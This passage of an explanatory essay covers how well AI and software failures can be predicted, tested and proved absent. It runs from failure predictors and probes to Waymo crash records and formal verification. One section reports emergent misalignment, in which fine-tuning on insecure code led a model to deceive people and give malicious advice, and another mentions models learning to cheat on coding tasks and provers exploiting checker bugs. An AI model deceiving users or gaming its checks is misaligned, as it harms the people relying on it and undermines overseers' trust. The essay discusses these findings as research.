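The difficulty score does so well because 99.66 per cent of the pairs used to calculate the AUROC compare attempts at different issues. Shi and Assunção illustrate this with an imaginary model that fixes 90 per cent of easy bugs and 10 per cent of hard ones. The two kinds are equally common, and the outcome of each attempt is otherwise random. Someone who knows only which bugs are hard gets an AUROC of 0.90. But if the model makes two attempts at the same bug and only one succeeds, that person can only guess which one it was.

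They therefore also compared attempts at the same issue by different models. The difficulty score gets exactly 0.5 on these pairs, because it is the same for both attempts. Knowing only which model made each attempt gives 0.72, and the predictors got about 0.60. When a generally weaker model succeeded and a stronger one failed, the predictors ranked the two attempts correctly only 42 per cent of the time. This suggests the predictors had mostly learned to recognise the weaker models from their style of work.

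When each model tries an issue only once, a failure could mean either that the attempt was bad or that the model could never solve the issue. Shi and Assunção therefore ran a pilot analysis on older records, in which two Llama models had each tried 522 issues at least four times. Differences in difficulty between issues accounted for 53 per cent of the variation in outcomes, and differences between attempts by the same model at the same issue accounted for 42 per cent. Only 4.6 per cent came from one model being particularly good at certain issues, and this advantage appeared on about 15 of the 522 issues.

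The 42 per cent limits what anyone can foresee before an attempt begins. If a model fixes a particular bug half the time, even someone who knows everything about the bug and the model can only give even odds. Signs of failure may appear during the attempt, but these predictors did not detect them.

The manager needs to know why an attempt is likely to fail, because she should retry after a bad attempt but give a hard bug to a person or a stronger model. In the imaginary example, nine-tenths of the failures are on hard bugs, where a second attempt works only one time in ten. An alarm that responds to difficulty will mostly go off for failures that a retry won't fix, and will miss the ones that a retry would fix.

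Choosing a different model for each issue also helps less than the models' combined results suggest. The best of the seven models solved 76.8 per cent of the issues, and 86.8 per cent were solved by at least one of them. But a program that read each issue's description and picked a model for it gained only 0.41 percentage points over always using the best model, too little to distinguish from no gain. Luck can produce most of a gap like the one between 76.8 and 86.8 per cent. If one model succeeds 70 per cent of the time on every issue and another 60 per cent, at least one of them will succeed 88 per cent of the time, but two attempts by the better model would succeed at least once 91 per cent of the time.

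The study covers one set of issues and one program for running the agents, and more sophisticated predictors might pick up signs that these ones missed. The 42 per cent figure comes from older models and may be different for current ones. The difficulty score can't be used for a new bug, because it requires 16 other models to have tried the bug already. Faulty tests can also make an issue look hard, just as faulty answer keys can make models seem to share errors.

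### Wrong the same way, or differently each time

Repeated attempts also show whether a model keeps making the same mistake. Suppose the right answer to a question is 20, and someone asks a model the question ten times. It answers 22 five times and 24 five times. The average is 23, so the steady part of its error, called the *bias*, is 3. The answers also differ from their own average by 1 each time, which gives a *variance* of 1. The average squared error is the sum of a steady part and a variable part:

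average squared error = bias² + variance = 9 + 1 = 10

*Error-incoherence* is the share of the total error that is variable. Here it is 10 per cent. Another model might answer 17 five times and 23 five times. Its average, 20, is right, so all of its error is variable and its error-incoherence is 100 per cent.

Anyone with the record of the model that averages 23 can predict that its next answer will be too high, and can subtract 3. The other model's next answer could be too high or too low, with no way to predict which, but averaging several of its answers would remove most of the error.

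Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured error-incoherence in Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 models. They tested the models on tasks that included software issues and questions about graduate-level science, general knowledge and AI safety. They generally collected at least 30 answers to each question and adapted the formula above to each kind of task.

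Hägele and colleagues found that error-incoherence was higher when models reasoned for longer or took more actions, on every task where they could measure it. Harder questions tend to need more reasoning, so difficulty could have explained this. To check, they compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer ones were about as accurate overall, but their errors were much less consistent. A model may reason for longer because its reasoning has already gone wrong, so this doesn't show that longer reasoning causes inconsistency. When the researchers instructed models to use a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for all of them except Sonnet 4.

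Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions. On the hardest questions it stayed the same or rose with model size, though that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models got larger, their bias shrank faster than their variance, meaning that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably over many steps.

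Hägele and colleagues infer that when very capable AI systems fail at long, complex tasks, the failures may resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But bias can only be measured where there is a known right answer, and they believe the training goals matched the intended ones on their tasks. If developers trained a system towards a badly chosen goal, bias could come to make up most of its error as it became more capable. The experiments also did not test why longer attempts are less consistent.

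Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, object to the measure itself. Their main criticism is about the multiple-choice tests of downloadable models, in which each answer is a single letter. The total error is roughly the number of wrong answers, and the variable part is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's most common one. If the most common answer is right, the two numbers are the same, so all of the error counts as inconsistency. The table applies this to ten answers to one question.

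| Right answer | Wrong answer B | Wrong answer C | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 100% |
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 67% |
| 1 | 9 | 0 | 11% |

A model that is right nine times in ten gets the worst possible score, while one that gives the same wrong answer nine times in ten gets a very good score. As models become more accurate, their scores therefore tend to get worse, even if they change their answers less often. Graham and colleagues recalculated the results with four other measures, such as how often two answers to the same question disagree. On the hardest fifth of the general-knowledge questions, all four measures fell from the smallest model to the largest in each of three families.

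This seriously weakens the evidence that larger models are less consistent. Hägele and colleagues point out that a model can make fewer errors and still have higher error-incoherence, because the measure is a share. That share reasonably measures whether a model's errors follow a steady tendency, but is a poor guide to how erratic the model is.

The finding about longer reasoning looks more reliable. The flaw raises scores where accuracy is high, but accuracy was lower on the questions that took more reasoning, so the flaw would tend to hide the trend rather than create it. Also, the tests of Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's models required a probability for each option, so the table's simple count does not apply to them directly.

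Averaging repeated attempts reduces variable errors. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each science question, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, and bias stayed the same. Averaging is hard to do with actions, because an agent that has deleted the wrong file usually cannot undo the deletion and try again.

### Signs inside the model and in its wording

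A model's internal activity may contain information about its failures that is not available from outside the model. Researchers look for this information with a *probe*, a small statistical model trained to predict something from the numbers inside a larger one. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a language model would solve a mathematics or coding problem. The probes used only the model's internal activity after it had received the problem and before it had written anything.

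Most of the AUROCs were above 0.7, and they were usually higher than those of predictors that used only the words of the problem. But predictions got worse as the model improved. The table shows the results on mathematics problems for GPT-OSS-20B, a model with adjustable reasoning effort. The predictors estimated whether the most common of the model's five answers would be right.

| Reasoning effort | Problems solved | Simple probe | More flexible probe | Words of the problem only |
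|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.58 |

This may be because the extra reasoning corrected the most predictable failures first, as designers do when they fix the errors they can see and leave the ones that seem to have no pattern. But the more flexible probe did nearly as well at high effort as at low, so some of the information was still there in a form the simple probe couldn't use.

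Probes also showed that problems that are hard for people are not always hard for a model. Lugoloobi and colleagues used about 4,000 problems from a mathematics competition for secondary-school students, with data on how hard the students had found each one. From a model's internal activity, probes could estimate the difficulty for students with correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, but the model's own success rate with correlations of only 0.40 to 0.64. The estimates of the model's success rate still predicted its failures better than the students' results did. The gap between the two kinds of difficulty widened as reasoning effort increased, so a teacher's sense of which problems are hard would become a worse guide to where the model fails.

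Lugoloobi and colleagues used these predictions to send easy problems to cheap models and hard ones to expensive models. On one set of problems, this matched the accuracy of the best single model at up to 70 per cent lower cost. But the probe reads the model before it starts to answer, so it gives the same risk to every attempt at a problem and can't predict which attempts will go wrong.

Most users cannot see inside a model and have to rely on its wording. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, asked five downloadable models 142 factual questions, each in a complete form and a form missing something important. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the incomplete questions. They answered the rest and got 52 per cent of them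 wrong.

Across both forms, 75.3 per cent of wrong answers contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might", compared with 88.9 per cent of right answers. Of the hedged answers, 64 per cent were wrong, compared with 40 per cent of the others, so a hedge gave users some reason for doubt. But the wording separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.56, and the models hedged wrong answers to incomplete questions hardly more often than wrong answers to complete ones.

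Only 2.1 per cent of the wrong answers used words like "definitely", so the figure of 75.3 per cent doesn't mean that the wrong answers were usually emphatic. Nearly all the other unhedged wrong answers were plain statements or contained milder words such as "likely", which Sadi and colleagues did not count as hedges. Half the questions were deliberately incomplete, and the instructions asked for concise answers, which may have discouraged hedging. The models ran with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, so the results may not apply to a chatbot that uses more reasoning.

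Asking models how hard a problem is can mislead users. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 38 models 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, with and without an irrelevant passage that had a median length of 37 words. The passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points, and 37 of the 38 models did worse with it. Yet on average the models rated the problems as easier when the passage was included. Accuracy fell most on problems that a model rated as easy, which a user would be least likely to check.

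This experiment updates the earlier evidence about distracting information by including models that reason by default, which lost as much accuracy as the others. But when Akimitsu asked the same question five times, models with no reasoning mode tended to repeat one wrong answer, while reasoning models gave varying answers. A user who asks a reasoning model twice therefore has a better chance of noticing an error. With the other models, getting the same answer twice is weak evidence that it is right.

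### What users can learn

If models don't warn their users well, the users might still learn when to expect mistakes. Hussein Mozannar and colleagues tested this in 2023. They used a program to find groups of questions on which GPT-3.5 was unreliable, then described these groups to people. The lessons made no difference to how accurately people answered test questions with the model's help.

In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) thought that people's scores with the model's help might have been the wrong measure of how well they understood its errors. Someone may learn that the model is likely to get a law question wrong but not know the answer herself, so her score won't improve even though her understanding of the model has. The researchers therefore asked people only whether they would use the model for each question,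 and checked whether people avoided it on the questions it got wrong.

Twenty participants judged 20 questions, studied descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses, and then judged the same questions again. Eighteen did better the second time. Accuracy at predicting failures rose from 60 to 92 per cent on elementary mathematics, but fell from 64 to 12 per cent on moral scenarios and from 50 to 8 per cent on machine learning. The participants seem to have applied some descriptions to the wrong questions.

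The study was small, and its participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends, whom the researchers recruited after online workers had trouble with the instructions. Everyone received the lessons and saw the same questions twice, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the questions again. The lessons were about GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, and users of a current model would need new lessons.

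Better models may also leave less to teach. Stringham and colleagues sorted 4,900 school mathematics problems by the skill each one required, and looked for skills where a model was wrong at least once in every three attempts. GPT-3.5 had five such skills, which covered 37.6 per cent of its errors. GPT-4o, a stronger model, had one, which covered 11.2 per cent. A user could learn GPT-4o's weakness in a minute, but would still have no warning of nearly nine-tenths of its errors on those problems. (Other ways of sorting the problems might reveal more.)

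### What researchers expect

Researchers also find it hard to forecast how a model will perform on a task that nobody has tried, although they know more about models than most users do. For *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) collected 2,290 descriptions of tests from published papers, along with GPT-4's or GPT-4o's scores on them. They removed the test names and results from the descriptions and asked forecasters to predict each score on a scale from 0 to 100.

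Seven doctoral students who specialised in language processing and machine learning each predicted 20 scores from descriptions, and were off by 19.6 points on average. Always guessing the average score would have been off by 21.7 points. This comparison is a little unfair to the students, since the average was known only after the results were in. But it suggests that even specialists would learn much more about a failure rate by running a small test than by thinking about the task.

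GPT-5 did better than the students on the same questions. On the larger set of results from 2025, which came after its training data ended, it was off by 14.8 points, compared with 23.0 for always guessing the average score. It was better at ranking tasks than at predicting exact scores. When two parts of the same test differed only in their subject matter, it usually predicted correctly which one a model would score lower on, especially if the difference in scores was large. These rankings could help researchers decide which tests to build, but an error of 15 points is too large for deciding whether a system is safe to use, because the true failure rate could easily be 20 per cent when the forecast is 5 per cent.

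These forecasters knew what kind of failure to expect, because wrong answers on tests are familiar. In 2025, researchers reported a kind of failure they had not been looking for. They had further trained GPT-4o on examples in which it answered requests for code with insecure code, without mentioning the security flaws. The model then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, giving malicious advice, deceiving people and sometimes praising the Nazis. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*, because training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour had produced many others.

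Betley, Tan and colleagues discovered the effect reported in *Emergent Misalignment* by accident. Their slides for a 2025 conference trace it to their earlier work on whether models can describe their own learned behaviour. They had asked the model trained on insecure code whether it was aligned with human values, and the answer was no.

The researchers then checked whether others would have foreseen the result. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans, who led the work, describes "a little survey" in which the team asked people to predict the outcome without telling them that it was already known. The respondents did not expect it. Evans also knows of no earlier theory or argument that predicted this kind of generalisation.

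Hiding the result was sensible, because people who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was. But Evans does not say how many people took part, who they were or exactly what they were asked, so the survey is only modest evidence. People can be surprised by a result because they have never considered the question, and someone who had spent a week thinking about it might have done better.

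The effect has a plausible explanation in hindsight. Evans suggests that an assistant that secretly sabotages code but is otherwise helpful is a kind of character that rarely appears in the text models learn from. A generally malicious character is more familiar, so training may be more likely to produce one. The control experiments fit this explanation. The effect disappeared when the code had no flaws, and mostly disappeared when the user had asked for flawed code, for example to teach a class on computer security. But Evans says that nobody fully understands the effect, including why it varies so much between models.

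Once the researchers had described the effect, others could look for it and find it. Evans (2025) reported in an April talk, *Emergent Misalignment*, that it was stronger in the newer GPT-4.1. Researchers at Anthropic later produced it under more realistic conditions, by letting a model learn to cheat on coding tasks. Knowing about the effect did not prevent further surprises, though. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Evans says that Anthropic had trained internal models to help with any request, including harmful ones, so that it could measure their capabilities. These models turned out to have some malicious tendencies that the company had neither intended nor noticed.

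Even a researcher who knows that a model has this problem can't say which of its answers will show it. Graham and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the insecure code and then asked it 20 times who it was. Its answers described five incompatible identities, while the ordinary GPT-4.1's answers were all compatible. Across 175 questions, the retrained model's answers were as varied as if it held about 2.4 equally common positions on each, compared with an average of 1.06 for 16 ordinary models. Some of this inconsistency may be general damage from the extra training, because the model's score on a school mathematics test also fell by 16 percentage points.

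## What testing and proof can show

A hundred trials are enough to show that a system fails about a fifth of the time. Showing that a system almost never fails takes far more trials, because most of them will not produce a failure.

### What a clean record is worth

Suppose a system has the same probability *p* of failing on every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester who sees such a clean run can work out how large *p* would have to be to make the run surprising. By convention, a result is surprising if it had less than a 5 per cent chance of happening, so the limit is where

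(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After *n* trials without a failure, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*.

So 3,000 trials without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, and showing that the rate is below 1 in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, so the tester would need about 4.7 million trials in total.

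The system's failure rate may be much lower than 3/*n*, or even zero, but the record can't show that. The record is also a weak guide to how long the system will go without failing. If every value of *p* seemed equally likely before the test, *n* clean trials give only about an even chance that the next *n* will be clean too.

The tester has to set the number of trials beforehand. If she starts again after every failure, even a system that fails once in 1,000 trials will eventually pass 3,000 in a row, after about 19,000 trials on average.

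### Aircraft software and test drives

A failure rate of one in a million is far too high for the software that flies an airliner. In a 1993 NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for ten billion hours on average before failing. Seeing one failure would take about 1.14 million years with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

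They also examined the shortcut of recording how the failure rate falls as programmers fix bugs and then extending the trend. In one experiment, the chance of failure per input was 98 per cent after the first fix and less than 0.1 per cent after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aviation standard after 23 fixes. But the last of those bugs would cause a failure so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years.

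Another shortcut is to have three teams write the program separately and use the majority answer. Suppose each version fails in one hour out of 10,000. If they fail independently, two of them will fail in the same hour about three times in 100 million hours. But if each pair shares just one in a hundred of its failures, two will fail together a hundred times as often. Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence at such low failure rates. Rival language models also make overlapping errors, which is another reason to doubt independence.

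Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concludes that the levels of reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest".

The numbers for cars are smaller but still discouraging. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the American research organisation RAND, started from the rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads. A fleet of self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

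That is the best case, because it assumes that nobody dies. To estimate a death rate of that size to within 20 per cent, the fleet would have to drive until 96 people had died, which would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone could not establish the cars' safety before the public started using them.

### The record of a driverless fleet

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has since covered nearly the shorter of those distances, mainly by putting its cars into service. By the end of June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo publishes these crash rates per million miles:

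| Crashes involving | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| An airbag going off in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The human rates come from police records for the same areas, and Waymo adjusts them to match the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate, because by one official estimate the police never hear about 32 per cent of injury crashes. Without that correction the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's rate would still be about 74 per cent lower.

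Some independent support comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the research institute of American car insurers, which studied 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that the institute found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile than for human drivers, although the overall crash rate in Austin was 4 per cent higher. Outsiders depend on Waymo's cooperation for such studies because, as IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* notes, companies must report their crashes but not their miles.

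Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that some critics object to the human average because it includes old cars and distracted drivers. They say the comparison mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. That may be a good reason to give the driving software less credit, but it doesn't reduce the difference in injuries.

Clubic reports that Waymo hasn't driven far enough to analyse fatal crashes separately. Even if nobody had died in those 271.3 million miles, the upper limit from the rule of three would be 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, about the average that Kalra and Paddock used for human drivers. Waymo added 50 million miles in its latest three months, and at that pace it would take more than forty years to reach 8.8 billion.

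### Buses, floods and the rule of three

In the United States, drivers generally have to stay stopped while a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a notice from NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, says that Waymo's system passed 100 million miles in July 2025. On 22 September, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus, then drove round the front of it and past the stop arm, near students who were getting off.

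NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's own account, gives the cause of this type of failure. The cars had a feature that kept them from blocking buses. It had caused no such failures until 20 August, when Waymo released software that predicted other road users' behavior differently. After that, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on. The fault affected 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions, and it had updated every car by 17 November.

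NHTSA later opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the reported incidents came after it, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

The rule of three assumes that the system stays the same, but the first hundred million miles came from earlier versions of the software. Strictly speaking, the count of clean trials started again on 20 August. The old record is still useful, because an update leaves most of the program unchanged, but the rule gives no way to work out how much of the record still applies.

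The rule also assumes that trials are independent. All 3,067 cars had the same fault at once, so adding more cars with the same software doesn't add independent tests of how the software responds to a school bus. Chatbot testers can also mistake repeated trials for independent ones. Suppose a tester asks a chatbot 100 questions, 30 times each, and every answer is right. If the chatbot always answers a given question in the same way, she has run only 100 independent trials, not 3,000, and the upper limit on its failure rate is 3 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent.

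Finally, the cases a system meets in use have to resemble the cases in the test. In April 2026, Waymo filed a recall of 3,791 vehicles because they might slow down and then drive into standing water on higher-speed roads. The recall followed severe weather in San Antonio, where a Waymo car had entered a flooded road, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026). In a letter, NHTSA explains that Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps as a temporary measure.

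A car that fails on every flooded road could complete 3,000 test trips without a failure if no trip included a flooded road. The rule would then give a limit of 1 failure in 1,000 trips. In a city where one trip in a hundred includes a flooded road, the true rate would be 1 in 100, ten times that limit. An opponent can widen the gap by seeking out the untested cases, as the programs that beat KataGo did.

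### What a proof covers

A proof can cover cases that nobody thought to test. Many programs store whole numbers in 32 binary digits, which allows values from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. A function that removes the minus sign from a number works for every value except the lowest, because 2,147,483,648 doesn't fit. The standard function in the programming language Java returns the lowest value unchanged. Three thousand random tests have less than one chance in a million of including it. But someone who tries to prove that the result is never negative has to account for every value, and the proof will fail for this one.

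*Formal verification* means proving, by rules that a computer can check, that a program meets a *specification*, a precise statement of what the program must do. A successful proof rules out every violation of the specification, so there is no failure rate to estimate. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the proof only has to work for one program.

The specification may not match what its author intended. Suppose a programmer wants a program that sorts lists, but specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that specification. Requiring the output to contain the same items as the input solves the problem. Such missing requirements are easy to think of for sorting, but harder for driving. It is sensible to require a car to keep out of the way of buses and to stay stopped for a school bus, but these requirements can conflict,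 and someone has to decide beforehand which takes priority.

Proofs about software also rest on assumptions about whatever the software runs on. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, proved that the core of an operating system, about 8,700 lines of code, met its specification. They assumed that the hardware worked correctly, as did the compiler, which translates code into machine instructions. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three systems with correctness proofs and found 16 bugs caused by violated assumptions, mostly where verified code interacted with unverified code.

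Researchers can prove properties of neural networks too. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) verified requirements for networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Those networks take a few numbers as input, such as distance and speed, so engineers can write the requirements as inequalities. But nobody knows how to write inequalities that are true of a camera image exactly when it shows a school bus.

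### Crossing a river

Engineers who want to prove something about the world have to list the conditions it depends on. John McCarthy, the American computer scientist who gave artificial intelligence its name, thought no such list could be complete, and called this the *qualification problem*. In *Circumscription* (1980) he gave the example of crossing a river in a rowing boat. The boat must have oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other, and it must not leak. Someone can always think of another condition to add.

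People cross rivers by boat without checking everything that could go wrong, because they assume that nothing is wrong unless they have some sign of it. McCarthy proposed a formal version of this habit, in which a program treats the obstacles it can infer from what it knows as the only ones. This differs from ordinary proof, in which a theorem stays proved when someone learns a new fact. The conclusion that the boat will get across has to be withdrawn as soon as someone notices a hole in the boat.

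So a machine that assumes there are no further obstacles will sometimes be wrong, and one that must rule out every obstacle before acting will never act. This is the same choice between making errors and giving no answer, but here it comes from ignorance of the world rather than a limit on computation.

An engineer could add an item for "anything else that might go wrong" and give it a small probability. But usually the only source for that number is experience with similar boats, so the proof would then depend on testing, with all the limits of the rule of three.

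### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers nevertheless want proof to be central to AI safety. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification as long as the world model is right.

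For an AI that runs a power grid, the world model would describe how switching decisions change the load on each transmission line. The specification might be that no line ever exceeds its rated load. The verifier would have to prove each decision safe before the AI could carry it out. If the verifier found no proof, the grid would stay as it was or fall back on a simple procedure.

Part of the argument for proof is that testing has gaps. If a single failure could be catastrophic, nobody can safely let the system fail often enough to measure a failure rate, and a very capable system may act in situations that no test included. Proofs also reduce how much people have to trust the AI, because they can check a proof without understanding how the AI reached its decision or believing that its goals are good. Dalrymple and colleagues also allow for guarantees that only put an upper limit on the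 probability of harm.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson replies that a proof is about symbols, so its conclusions hold in the physical world only to the extent that the symbols describe that world accurately. The description can be accurate for a small, well-understood device. But advocates of formal verification also hope to prevent disasters such as engineered pandemics, and Dickson argues that nobody can model human biology accurately enough to prove that a given molecule is harmless.

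The grid example shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose one line needs maintenance and can carry only 80 per cent of its rated load. If the world model leaves this out, the verifier may give a valid proof that a 90 per cent load is safe, and the line will still fail. A supporter can answer that a world model must be cautious but need not be complete. If the model had assumed that every line could carry only 70 per cent, the proof would have protected this one. That works for weak lines, though it leaves some capacity unused. It doesn't help with a tree falling on the line or a hacker feeding the AI false readings, unless someone thought of those as well. The approach therefore looks most promising for machines with few moving parts and a lot of spare capacity, and least promising for an assistant that talks to the public about anything.

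The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has backed the idea with a £59 million programme, which Dalrymple designed. Meanwhile, proofs have become much easier to produce. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025) gave language models thousands of formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs that they met them. Success rates were 82 per cent in Dafny, a programming language built for verification, and 27 per cent in Lean, a language that mathematicians use. Better provers help with the verifier, but Dickson objected to the world model, which they do not improve.

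### A fallible prover with a reliable checker

In pure mathematics there is no physical world to model, and it supplies the best counterexample to the claim that intelligent systems must make mistakes. The arrangement is simple:

1. Someone writes a statement in a formal language such as Lean.
2. A language model writes a possible proof. It may be nonsense.
3. A small program, the *kernel*, checks that every step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps by one of a fixed list of rules.
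4. If the kernel accepts the proof, the system announces the theorem. Otherwise the system announces nothing, and the model may try again.

If the kernel works and the axioms are true, the system never outputs a false statement, however unreliable the model is, so it is infallible on a domain in the sense used so far. A model that finds a valid proof in only one of 1,000 attempts has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one in 3,000 attempts, by the same calculation as the rule of three. Failed attempts use computing time, but users never see them.

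Solved games and lookup tables are infallible on a domain too, but only because people have already worked out every case. This system can prove things nobody knew. On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a model it had not yet released, many with Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that results without formal proofs could contain errors.

Turing's 1947 remark holds only partly here. The pair is infallible and still produces work that would earn a human mathematician a reputation, which counts against the remark. But the pair depends on the model, which nobody expects to be infallible. The model can try an unpromising idea because a wrong guess does no harm, which is close to the fair play that Turing asked for. The pair also gives no answer when the model finds no proof, and for some statements no proof exists.

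So the claim that every intelligent system gives wrong answers is false if we count the checker as part of the system and allow the system to decline to answer. The claim might still be true of the part that proposes answers.

The arrangement works because checking a formal proof is mechanical and usually far easier than finding it. For some other problems, as the theorem on checking answers showed, checking an answer is harder than finding one. A doctor can't use a kernel to find out whether a patient has the harmless condition or the serious one, because the answer doesn't follow from any axioms she has.

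### Proving the wrong theorem

Even in mathematics, the kernel checks only that the proof fits the formal statement. Someone still has to check that the statement means what it should, and small conventions can change its meaning. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0. So 0 − 1 = 0, which means that *n* − 1 = *n* for some natural number *n*. A reader who didn't know the convention would think that an obviously false statement had a valid proof.

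Assumptions that contradict each other are worse, because any conclusion follows from them. If a careless translation of a hard problem requires a number to be both even and odd, a model can prove the conclusion in a few lines, and the kernel will correctly accept the proof.

*miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) found that the ordinary-language and Lean versions differed for more than half the problems in a widely used set of 488 competition problems. It also tested AI systems on the whole task, starting from the problem in words. The best combination of systems got about 36 per cent right on the original set and 70 per cent after the researchers corrected the statements. Much of the apparent failure had therefore come from the benchmark.

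A mismatch can also make a result look more impressive than it is. In late 2025 an AI system from the company Harmonic used Lean to prove the statement listed as number 124 on a website of problems by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The problem is about writing large numbers as sums of powers, and the website's wording allowed 1 to count as a power. In 1996 Erdős and three colleagues had also posed a harder version that excludes 1. The proof was valid, but it didn't settle that version.

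Mathematicians can reduce this risk by reading the statement, which is usually much shorter than the proof. The statement of Fermat's last theorem takes one line. But a statement about the Hodge conjecture, one of the subjects of OpenAI's manuscripts, depends on layers of definitions that few people can check, and an error in any of them changes what the theorem means.

The kernel can also be wrong. *Coq Coq Correct!* (Sozeau, Boulier and colleagues, 2020) reports that people had found an average of one critical bug a year in Coq, another widely used proof checker. Such bugs rarely mattered when the proofs came from mathematicians, who had no wish to exploit them. But when a model is trained to get its proofs accepted, the training also rewards false proofs that get through because of a bug. Checking each proof with a second, independently written kernel makes it less likely that a false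 one will be accepted, though how much less depends on whether the two kernels have any bugs in common.

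## Oversight and the standard to expect of a fallible system

Shared bugs are also a problem when people do the checking. Most AI output can't go through a proof checker, so companies rely on employees or other AI systems to catch its errors, and these reviewers make mistakes too.

### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose a system does 10,000 tasks and gets 100 of them wrong. A reviewer checks all the work and misses 10 per cent of the errors, so 10 get through. If a second reviewer also misses 10 per cent, independently of the first, 1 of those 10 will get through.

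Now suppose that 5 of the 100 errors are invisible to every reviewer, perhaps because all the reviewers use the same out-of-date manual. Each reviewer still misses 10 errors, made up of the 5 invisible ones and 5 of the other 95. The second reviewer catches nearly all the visible errors that the first one missed, but none of the invisible ones, so about 5 errors get past both.

| Reviewers | Errors let through if all are visible | Errors let through if 5 are invisible |
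|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 1 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 5.0 |

A manager who tested each reviewer separately would find a 10 per cent miss rate in both cases, so she couldn't tell which column applied to her team. Extra reviewers also reject more good work. If each wrongly flags 2 per cent of the 9,900 correct tasks, the second reviewer adds about 194 false alarms and catches at most 9 more errors.

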